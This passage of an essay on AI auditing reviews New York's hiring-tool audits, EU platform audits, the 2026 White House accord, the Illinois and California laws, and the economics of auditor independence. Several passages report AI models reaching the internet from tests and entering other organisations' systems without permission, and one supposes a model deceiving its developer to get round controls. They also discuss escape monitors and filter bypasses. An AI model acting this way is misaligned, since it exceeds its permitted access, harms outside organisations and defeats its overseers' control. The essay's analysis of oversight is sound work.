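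Later audits looked less flattering. Of the 116 audits Gerchick and colleagues could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both results can hold because an audit reports ratios for many groups, so half the audits can contain a low ratio even if most ratios are high. Still, the later audits show that some employers publish unflattering figures.

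It also revealed problems with the figures themselves. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those applicants out. If the example above had included 20 more applicants of unknown sex, all of them women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool had advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because it assigns every unknown applicant to whichever group is being considered. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

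Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The rules allow test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and one auditor generated random scores for imaginary applicants. The rules also let employers pool their data, so an employer could post an audit based mostly or entirely on how other companies use the tool.

News outlets, vendors and auditors still made confident claims. News outlets had described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed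 anything. Gerchick and colleagues don't show that employers relaxed their own checks as a result, which is what would make false credibility harmful.

The city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, was not well placed to correct any of this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. It had also failed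 to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

Suppose the agency notices one problem in seventeen and fines each offender it catches the maximum for a full year. The expected fine for a defective audit is then about $32,000 if the agency reviews that audit, and nothing otherwise. This is the deterrence condition from the furniture company with a very small p × d.

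The law did affect some employers in a way the published audits can't show. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether, despite the lack of enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Applicants may or may not be better off, since human recruiters discriminate too and no law requires anyone to audit them.

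### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that auditors give a separate opinion on each obligation, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The obligations include clear terms of service and prompt replies to people who report illegal content. Platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Some of these risks come from recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees, so the audits partly cover AI.

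Audit results under the EU's Digital Services Act look stricter than New York's. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms audited in 2024, all but Wikipedia, received at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 21 did. The exceptions were Snapchat, whose report was positive with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, whose report was fully positive. KPMG, which performs some of these audits, found that negative opinions were most common on the rule that platforms must promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. On that rule, 43 per cent of the audit reports were negative.

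Auditors were therefore willing to criticise the companies that paid them, but they were much gentler about systemic risk, where criticism would have mattered most. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found mostly positive opinions on how platforms assess and reduce these risks. The auditors largely checked procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a remedy. When they suggested improvements, they tended to ask for clearer policies. At least three advised a platform to write down when a new feature needs a fresh risk assessment, but did not judge whether any recent feature should have had one.

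This is close to what Power would predict. An auditor can count late replies, but the law offers no settled benchmark for judging whether a platform has underestimated its effect on elections. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned before the first reports appeared that traditional audit firms would bring habits that could erode the law. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, went on to perform 17 of the first 19 audits.

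Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, gives examples of those habits. In auditing Facebook, EY copied the text of the law into the report as its audit criteria, adding Meta's own definitions where they existed. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY's report doesn't mention the problem. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". A reader who saw only that an independent firm had audited YouTube might well assume the firm had examined the recommendations.

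EY and KPMG also skipped several obligations that the European Commission, which enforces the law, was already investigating. They argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the law for skipping these obligations, and doing so leaves out of the audits the ones where there is most reason to suspect a violation.

FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), judged the obligations under investigation anyway and gave the only negative opinions on systemic risk in the first round. Among other things, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, partly on the ground that the Commission might reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO, as the law allows, and BDO gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation. Albert adds that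 the British regulator had recently fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. It had been investigating since 2023, before any audit report existed, so the audits can't have prompted the case. KPMG counts 15 investigations and traces them to the Commission's own requests for information. Three had ended by the time of its count, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

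The audits have been more useful as a source of information. Auditors had to report the platforms' own benchmarks, so the public learned that Facebook treats someone as a frequent offender after seven infringements in a year and then blocks them for 24 hours. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reports that the Commission and national regulators searched the first audits and risk assessments for the most common risks.

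There is little evidence that platforms changed. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) has a category for breaches that the company has since fixed, so auditors expect some fixes. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the platforms' first and second risk reports and found no meaningful change in how they describe and address threats to elections and public debate.

### Which audits led to change

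Researchers were auditing AI systems for years before the recent laws requiring such audits. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with work by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and government bodies. They looked for any documented consequence, including press coverage, and found that only some of the audits had led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Among academic studies of particular products, models or algorithms, only 14 per cent used the word "accountability" in the abstract.

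Journalists had the most impressive record. Their investigations contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich patients in cities. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, helped overturn the use of an algorithm to set students' A-level grades. By contrast, Birhane and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the consultancies' audits had changed anything, partly because companies keep the results private.

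The people who ran the successful audits tended to name a specific product, demand a specific change and publicise the results. Birhane and colleagues think this matters more than whether the auditor works for the company or when the audit takes place. But their comparison can't establish that the audits caused the changes. As examples outside academia, they chose well-known organisations, which are well known partly because of their successes. The effects of academic audits also tend to emerge gradually after publication, so the comparison may understate them.

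*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries who worked in or around AI ethics auditing, helps explain the weak results in the private sector. The audits followed the stages of a financial audit but usually lacked a sound way to measure success and seldom led to a report for outsiders. They concentrated on bias, privacy and whether anyone could explain a system's decisions, and gave little attention to the wider setting in which people used the system. The auditors also struggled to interpret vague regulations. Even so, according to the study, they were building methods that others could use.

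Both studies describe the field before the first DSA reports appeared. Later evidence from New York and Europe shows that a legal duty can solve one of the problems, since dozens of audits that might have stayed private are now public. The published audits also show that some of them examined little.

### Weak rules or a weak idea?

Supporters of audit can reply that these cases show what happens when legislators design audits badly and nobody enforces them. New York set no pass mark, created no public register and let employers decide whether the law applied to them. The EU asked auditors to judge systemic risk before anyone had agreed on what a good assessment contains.

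Two comparisons support this reply. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32 audits where the city agency had found one, so a more careful reader could have caught many of them. FTI worked under the same law as EY and KPMG but reached much firmer conclusions. Holznagel acknowledges that X may also have complied less well than other platforms, but that wouldn't explain why the other firms skipped obligations that were under investigation and FTI didn't.

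Many of the remedies are fairly cheap. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, and the agency to keep a public archive so that nobody could quietly replace a bad result. Each report would identify the version of the tool, and audits would cover more groups. The New York agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

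A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that better rules will last, or that they will improve more than the paperwork. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped New York's definition of a hiring tool and helped keep age and disability out of the audits. In Europe, X could replace a critical auditor within a year. If companies can usually influence the rules or the choice of auditor, weak audits are a predictable result.

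Settling this would take a separate measure of what happens to the people the audits are supposed to protect, because both sides expect companies under pressure to produce better-looking reports. For hiring, researchers could send employers matched fictitious applications, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, before and after a city strengthens its law. They could then compare the change in callbacks with the change among similar employers in cities without such a law. If weak design was the problem, the gap in callbacks between groups should narrow more where the law became stronger. If audit is mainly a ritual, employers will post more reports with higher impact ratios, but the gap will stay the same. Counting callbacks would also cover employers that gave up their automated tools and went back to human recruiters.

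New York may soon provide part of this test. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a tougher agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff, a research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. If employers had been hiding bad audits, stricter enforcement should at first make the published results look worse, because those audits would come out, so many excellent results right away would be a reason for suspicion.

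For the DSA, researchers could track each negative audit opinion into the next audit round and then test the platform themselves, for example by reporting illegal posts and timing the replies, as evaluators did under an earlier German law. It would be harder to measure whether the audits reduce systemic risks. Researchers could compare platforms just above and just below 45 million users, but there are too few of them for a reliable result, and those above the threshold also face many other duties.

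Mökander expected academic researchers to do most of the research on whether AI audits are effective. They will learn more if supporters of audit say in advance how large an improvement they expect and how soon. Otherwise every disappointing result can become an argument for a stricter audit, as Power observed of company failures.

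## What laws and company commitments now ask of AI auditors

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, California passed two laws on who may audit AI, and six companies promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so nobody can measure their effect yet. But the rules already settle much of what is decisive in agency theory, such as who picks the auditor and who sees the full report. The table compares the White House accord and the Illinois Act with the European Union's AI Act, which requires outside checks on a few kinds of system.

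| | White House accord | Illinois Act | EU AI Act, for some high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The company | The developer | The developer, from bodies that governments have designated |
| Who pays? | Not specified | The developer | The developer |
| What are the criteria? | Whether controls work "as intended" | The Act's rules on safety frameworks, including the developer's own framework | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
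| What may the auditor see? | Not specified | Everything reasonably necessary | Technical documents, relevant data and, as a last resort, the model |
| Who reads the full report? | A committee of the board | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | The developer, and authorities that ask for it |
| What follows a bad report? | The company is supposed to fix the problem | Publication, and perhaps a fine for the violation it reveals | No certificate, so no sale |

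California's laws are not in the table because they regulate auditors and don't require anyone to hire one.

### The White House accord and financial control

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or unauthorised hacking. An internal team should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

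Large companies control their money in much the same way. If large payments need two signatures, internal auditors check that managers obtain them, an outside auditor examines a sample, and both report to the board's audit committee. At an AI developer, the equivalent of the two signatures might be a monitor that alerts staff when a model under test tries to reach the internet. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got online from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor could trigger such an alert on purpose and see whether anyone responded.

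The fourth layer addresses a weakness that became public on the day of the signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives can ignore a warning more easily if nobody above them hears it. Under the accord, directors should also hear such warnings, but they can ignore them too if they agree with the executives.

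The accord copies the structure of financial control without the detailed rules that make it work. Its third layer, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is a check on whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". But the company decides what is intended. If it builds a monitor to catch one escape attempt in three, and the monitor does so, the auditor can report that the monitor is operating as intended. This is very close to what Michael Power called the control of control.

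The accord also does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. A company could also choose a technical evaluator who tests its monitoring software but does not examine how managers decide to release a model.

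Others may fill some of these gaps. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which insures and certifies AI agents. The service combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. Quarterly tests would suit a fast-changing product better than a yearly examination. The accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so the companies may end up writing the criteria for their own audits.

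The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In the deterrence condition, the penalty F is whatever embarrassment, lost business or trouble with its board a company would suffer if it broke its word. The public may never learn of a breach, because the reports go to the board and the accord doesn't appear to require their publication. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

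### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois legislators had already gone further. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that their bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The term covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test spares small companies the expense of an audit, but it could also exempt a company that isn't trying to sell much, such as Safe Superintelligence, however capable its models become.

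The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects the model from theft. The Act doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable, so two developers can both pass by keeping promises that differ in strictness. One might promise to delay any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, while the other promises a delay only if the model could guide the novice through the whole process.

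The Act forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This rule is in the same section as the framework rules that the auditor has to check. An auditor could therefore reasonably check whether a developer's safety claims about its model are true, as well as whether the developer completed the steps it promised, though auditors may choose to check only the steps.

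The Act is concerned with catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Derek Mobley's complaint about Workday would be far outside the scope of an Illinois audit. Even some of the hacking incidents of 2026 might not have met the Act's definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 72 hours. If a model broke into another company's servers, the break-in would generally count only if it caused injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its own developer to get round the controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

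The Act gives auditors the access that Brundage and colleagues wanted for them. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with parts removed. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor must have experience of working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

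The auditor's report has to state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any important departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and explain what the auditor examined and how. This is far more informative than the tables of ratios that New York requires for hiring tools. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, removing what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain its reasons as far as it safely can.

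State officials get the redacted copy too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to the full report. Even when the attorney general asks for the report, the Act provides for access "with redactions". It also exempts any full report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators must have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. A developer might hand one over voluntarily or under a court order. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

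Suppose an auditor finds that a filter meant to block questions about biological weapons fails one time in twenty. The developer has a good reason to remove the description of how to get past the filter from the report. It might also remove the failure rate, arguing that the number would encourage people to try. The attorney general would then know that the filter had a fault but not how serious it was. Illinois could have avoided this by letting a few officials visit the developer's premises to read the full report, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

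### Who may be an auditor

The Illinois Act has no licensing system for auditors. California has begun to build one, though without requiring audits, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that would need the state's approval. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the register must exist by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". The term means an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

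California's AB 1405 will bar AI auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it, or from taking on an audit if a financial or personal connection would be likely to impair their judgement, according to the bill's official digest on CalMatters. The state will be able to investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. If the state is likely to find out about violations, the risk of losing all future clients gives auditors a reason not to do a client improper favours.

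However, no company has to become a client. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the 24 August amendments that made this explicit for developers and deployers. The amendments also removed a proposed state commission and the instructions to develop minimum safety standards. BSA still opposed the bill, arguing that a separate Californian system was premature while national and international standards were developing. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" and says working groups will help identify standards. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

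Where customers want an audited product, the register would help them tell a competent auditor from a lenient one. It would help outsiders less, because the developer whose $200 million launch harms them would not order an audit.

Outside checks can also involve large expenses beyond the auditor's fee. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Under a licensing system, the state will have to decide whether an auditor may accept this kind of help.

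Virginia is also studying whether to license auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* gives the law that ordered the study as HB 797, while DLA Piper cites SB 384; these are probably companion bills from the two chambers. A legislative commission is to recommend how a state agency could license independent verification organisations. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, hopes for a licensing bill in early 2027.

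The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would combine two measures that Illinois and California have adopted separately. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, attributes the draft to Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations, and DLA Piper says that large frontier developers would have to hire them. If Congress passed something like it, developers could probably follow the federal law instead of the Illinois Act. The Illinois Act allows this if the federal law requires audits at least as strict, but the White House accord is too vague to qualify.

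The European Union already combines official approval with compulsory checks, but only for a narrow range of systems. A developer of software that identifies people by their faces at a distance must use one of the EU's notified bodies unless it has fully applied official technical standards. AI in a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices, must also have one. Without a certificate, the developer can't sell the system, a much more direct consequence than any in Illinois. The AI Act also classes hiring tools as high-risk but lets developers check these tools themselves, so a European applicant in Mobley's position would depend on the developer's own assessment.

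The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models' risks, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator. The EU's voluntary code of practice does call for independent evaluators, except when a model is about as safe as an earlier one that met the code's conditions, or when the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

### What a fine can deter

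The Illinois Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, misleading the public and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fines.

By the deterrence condition, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must at least equal what the developer gains. Nobody knows what that chance will be. Suppose it is 80 per cent, which is generous considering how many problems New York's agency missed. Even the maximum fine for a repeat violation then deters only gains of up to

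0.8 × $3 million = $2.4 million.

The fine equals less than two days' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest the Act covers, and about 25 minutes' revenue for one with $50 billion. Comparing the fine with revenue only gives a sense of its size, since what a company gains by breaking the rules may be much smaller or much larger.

For some violations the fine may be roughly the right size. If an audit costs $2 million, a developer that skips it for the first time saves $2 million and expects to pay $800,000 in fines (80 per cent of $1 million), so skipping is profitable. The next time, it expects to pay $2.4 million, so hiring the auditor is cheaper.

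Suppose instead that a developer would gain $40 million by hiding a fault that would delay a launch. With an 80 per cent chance of being caught, it would be deterred only if it expected to lose at least $50 million when caught. The fine accounts for at most $3 million of that, so other losses would have to make up at least $47 million.

Customers could put some pressure on a developer by reading the redacted report and cancelling their contracts, and a developer selling shares also has to worry about investors. But this works only if the redacted report still contains the bad news. People harmed by a model can't sue for a violation of the Act, but the Act leaves their other legal rights intact. A victim suing for negligence could therefore cite an auditor's finding that the developer had ignored its own safety rules. Such a lawsuit might cost the developer far more than $3 million, but it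 could be brought only after somebody had been hurt.

The attorney general could also count violations separately. Ten misleading statements might bring fines of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine, a total of $28 million. If the chance of being caught stayed the same, fines of that size would deter gains of up to $22.4 million. The Act doesn't specify when several false statements count as a single violation, or whether a missed audit becomes a new violation every day. It does set a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to file a disclosure statement, a form that mostly identifies the company and its owners.

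Employees may do as much as auditors to raise the chance that a developer is caught breaking the rules, because an engineer who helped write a misleading safety report already knows where the problem is and an auditor has to find it. The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, and directors must normally see those reports every quarter.

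Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion. At the same 80 per cent chance of being caught, a fine of that size would deter gains of up to $1.2 billion, about 500 times as much as in Illinois. However, regulators seldom impose the maximum.

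### Stronger powers and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined federal legislation that would rely less on fines. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

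A power to block training could stop the misconduct before the developer profits from it. If the government halts the model, the developer never gets the $40 million from launching early, so the small size of the fine matters less. The auditor's findings would also become more important, because officials would need good evidence before using the power, and a mistaken order could be very expensive.

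Evaluators inside the company could provide some of that evidence. In a letter welcoming company leaders' calls for such evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that they have full control over what they write and be open about their methods, findings and access. Under the Illinois Act, by contrast, the developer decides which parts of the auditor's report to remove before anyone else reads it. Companies can offer better terms without a new law, but outsiders have reason to examine what they offer. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the independent evaluations that Anthropic permits will produce meaningful oversight.

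Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that a leading company will use safety rules to burden its rivals. It has some basis, because the cost of an audit doesn't grow in proportion to the company's size. A $5 million audit takes 1 per cent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million, but 0.01 per cent from one earning $50 billion. A smaller rival might also be unable to withstand a three-month wait. A revenue threshold like Illinois's reduces the problem, though it leaves companies just above the line at a disadvantage.

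Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, and large companies' support for a rule doesn't necessarily make it a bad one. Who writes the criteria and who can overrule the companies matter more. The accord, which Sacks praised, leaves more to the industry on both points than Amodei's plan does. The signatories develop the standards, each company chooses its own auditor, and no official can order a company to act on the auditor's findings.

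## Whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays it

Like any agent, an auditor has interests of her own, such as keeping the client and not working more hours than the fee covers, and the furniture company's shareholders can't see how carefully she reads the invoices. The Illinois law and the White House accord both let the developer choose its auditor. Whether that auditor reports a bad result depends largely on what she would lose by reporting it compared with keeping quiet.

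### What an auditor has to lose

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo analysed this choice in two 1981 articles, starting with the cost of changing auditors. For example, if an AI developer changed auditors, the new firm might have to spend $3 million learning how the developer trains and tests its models, and the developer might spend $2 million of staff time helping it. The current auditor could therefore earn up to $5 million more than its costs over future annual audits before the developer would gain by switching.

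Firms that compete for the contract foresee this profit, so they bid less than the first audit will cost them. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains this practice, known as low-balling, in its summary of DeAngelo's work. The trouble comes from the $5 million of future profit, which the client can threaten to take away. The low first bid isn't the source, because the auditor can't get that money back whatever it reports later.

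Now suppose the auditor discovers that the developer never ran some of the safety tests it described, and knows that the developer will dismiss it for saying so. An honest report costs it $5 million. If it conceals the problem and the truth comes out, it will lose $40 million in fines and departing clients. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected cost of concealment is

0.05 × $40 million = $2 million,

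so concealment pays. With a 15 per cent chance the expected cost is $6 million, and honesty pays. The two options break even at 12.5 per cent.

A rule against dismissing auditors would also help. If it cut the chance of losing the client to 40 per cent, an honest report would cost the auditor $2 million on average, and even a 5 per cent chance of exposure would offset that cost.

Much of the $40 million comes from other clients, so DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms are more independent than small ones because they have more business with other clients to lose. Some evidence fits this. Gunther and Moore cite studies finding that large audit firms charged higher fees, and that share prices responded more to announced profits when a major firm had audited the company. Simunic and Stein were less convinced. They objected that nobody had shown that auditors face large learning costs, and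 they found it unclear why a firm with more to lose should be better at discovering problems.

The argument also applies less well to AI, because there are few frontier developers. An audit firm that specialises in them might have six clients, and it would lose a sixth of its income if it offended one.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

By DeAngelo's reasoning, Arthur Andersen should have been one of the most independent auditors in the world. It had thousands of clients and revenue of about $9 billion in 2001. Enron, an energy company in Houston, paid it $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The total was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue.

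Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief. In February 2001 senior partners at Andersen, its auditor, discussed whether to drop Enron as a client and decided to keep it. One of them noted afterwards that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron's affairs after Enron complained. That autumn Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over four years, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen's staff had meanwhile shredded documents about the audit. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then almost nothing of the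 firm was left.

The collateral was real, and Andersen lost nearly all of it. One likely reason the prospect didn't deter anyone is that the firm and its partners had different things at stake. David Duncan, who led the audit, had built his career on Enron, and Andersen's thousands of other clients were not collateral for him. The firm may also have expected a much smaller penalty. In June 2001 it had paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, only $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion.

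Many people blamed the consulting fees, since an auditor that also sells advice has more to lose when a client leaves. Gunther and Moore point out that it could also lose more business from its other clients if they heard of a cover-up, so the fees could make an auditor either more or less independent. The studies they cite have mixed results. One found that companies that bought a lot of other services from their auditor were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests some manipulation of the figures. Another found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a company might fail.

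Gunther and Moore, writing in the year of Andersen's conviction, thought that markets had disciplined auditors well over the long run and that most companies' accounts were sound. Congress disagreed, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The Act also required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of an audit after five years. It gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, so that managers no longer hire the people who check them, but the company still pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the SEC had also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. The European Union later required a change, generally after ten years, though member states can allow extensions.

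The Act also ended the profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. In 2024 its inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 39 per cent of the audits inspected, down from 46 per cent the year before. Inspectors focus on risky audits, so the figure overstates the problem in audits generally, and a poorly supported opinion can still be right. Inspection does seem to affect auditors' behaviour. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America and found that those in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections were more willing to report that a client might not survive.

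The PCAOB also has a problem with independence. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy, so auditors don't control its income, but the SEC appoints its members, approves its budget and, since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, can remove members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. That provision was removed in the Senate on procedural grounds, but the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that summer at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

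Andersen's collapse also left only four large audit firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold illegal tax shelters, prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another firm. A threat to close an auditor is hard to believe when its clients have few other firms to hire.

The EU's Digital Services Act borrows several of these protections for the auditors of large platforms. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it, as X replaced FTI. FTI had been harsher than two of the Big Four, which is the opposite of what DeAngelo's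 argument about size would predict, though it is only one case.

### Hidden payments

DeAngelo's auditor keeps quiet to avoid losing a client. Economists have also studied bargains between the company and the auditor. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, final version 1986) models a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. Suppose a production engineer samples the parts that a worker makes and reports how many are faulty. If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, she can solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and basing the worker's pay on his reports.

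This solution fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. When a good report is worth $100 to the worker, he can give the engineer $50 to write one, and both gain at the principal's expense. If the principal has no other information about quality, she would do better not to hire the engineer. The reward needn't be money; at an audit firm, it might be next year's contract or a job for the partner who signed the report. Tirole also argues that long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, because each side can return favours. This favours rotating auditors, although DeAngelo points out that a new auditor has to learn the company from scratch.

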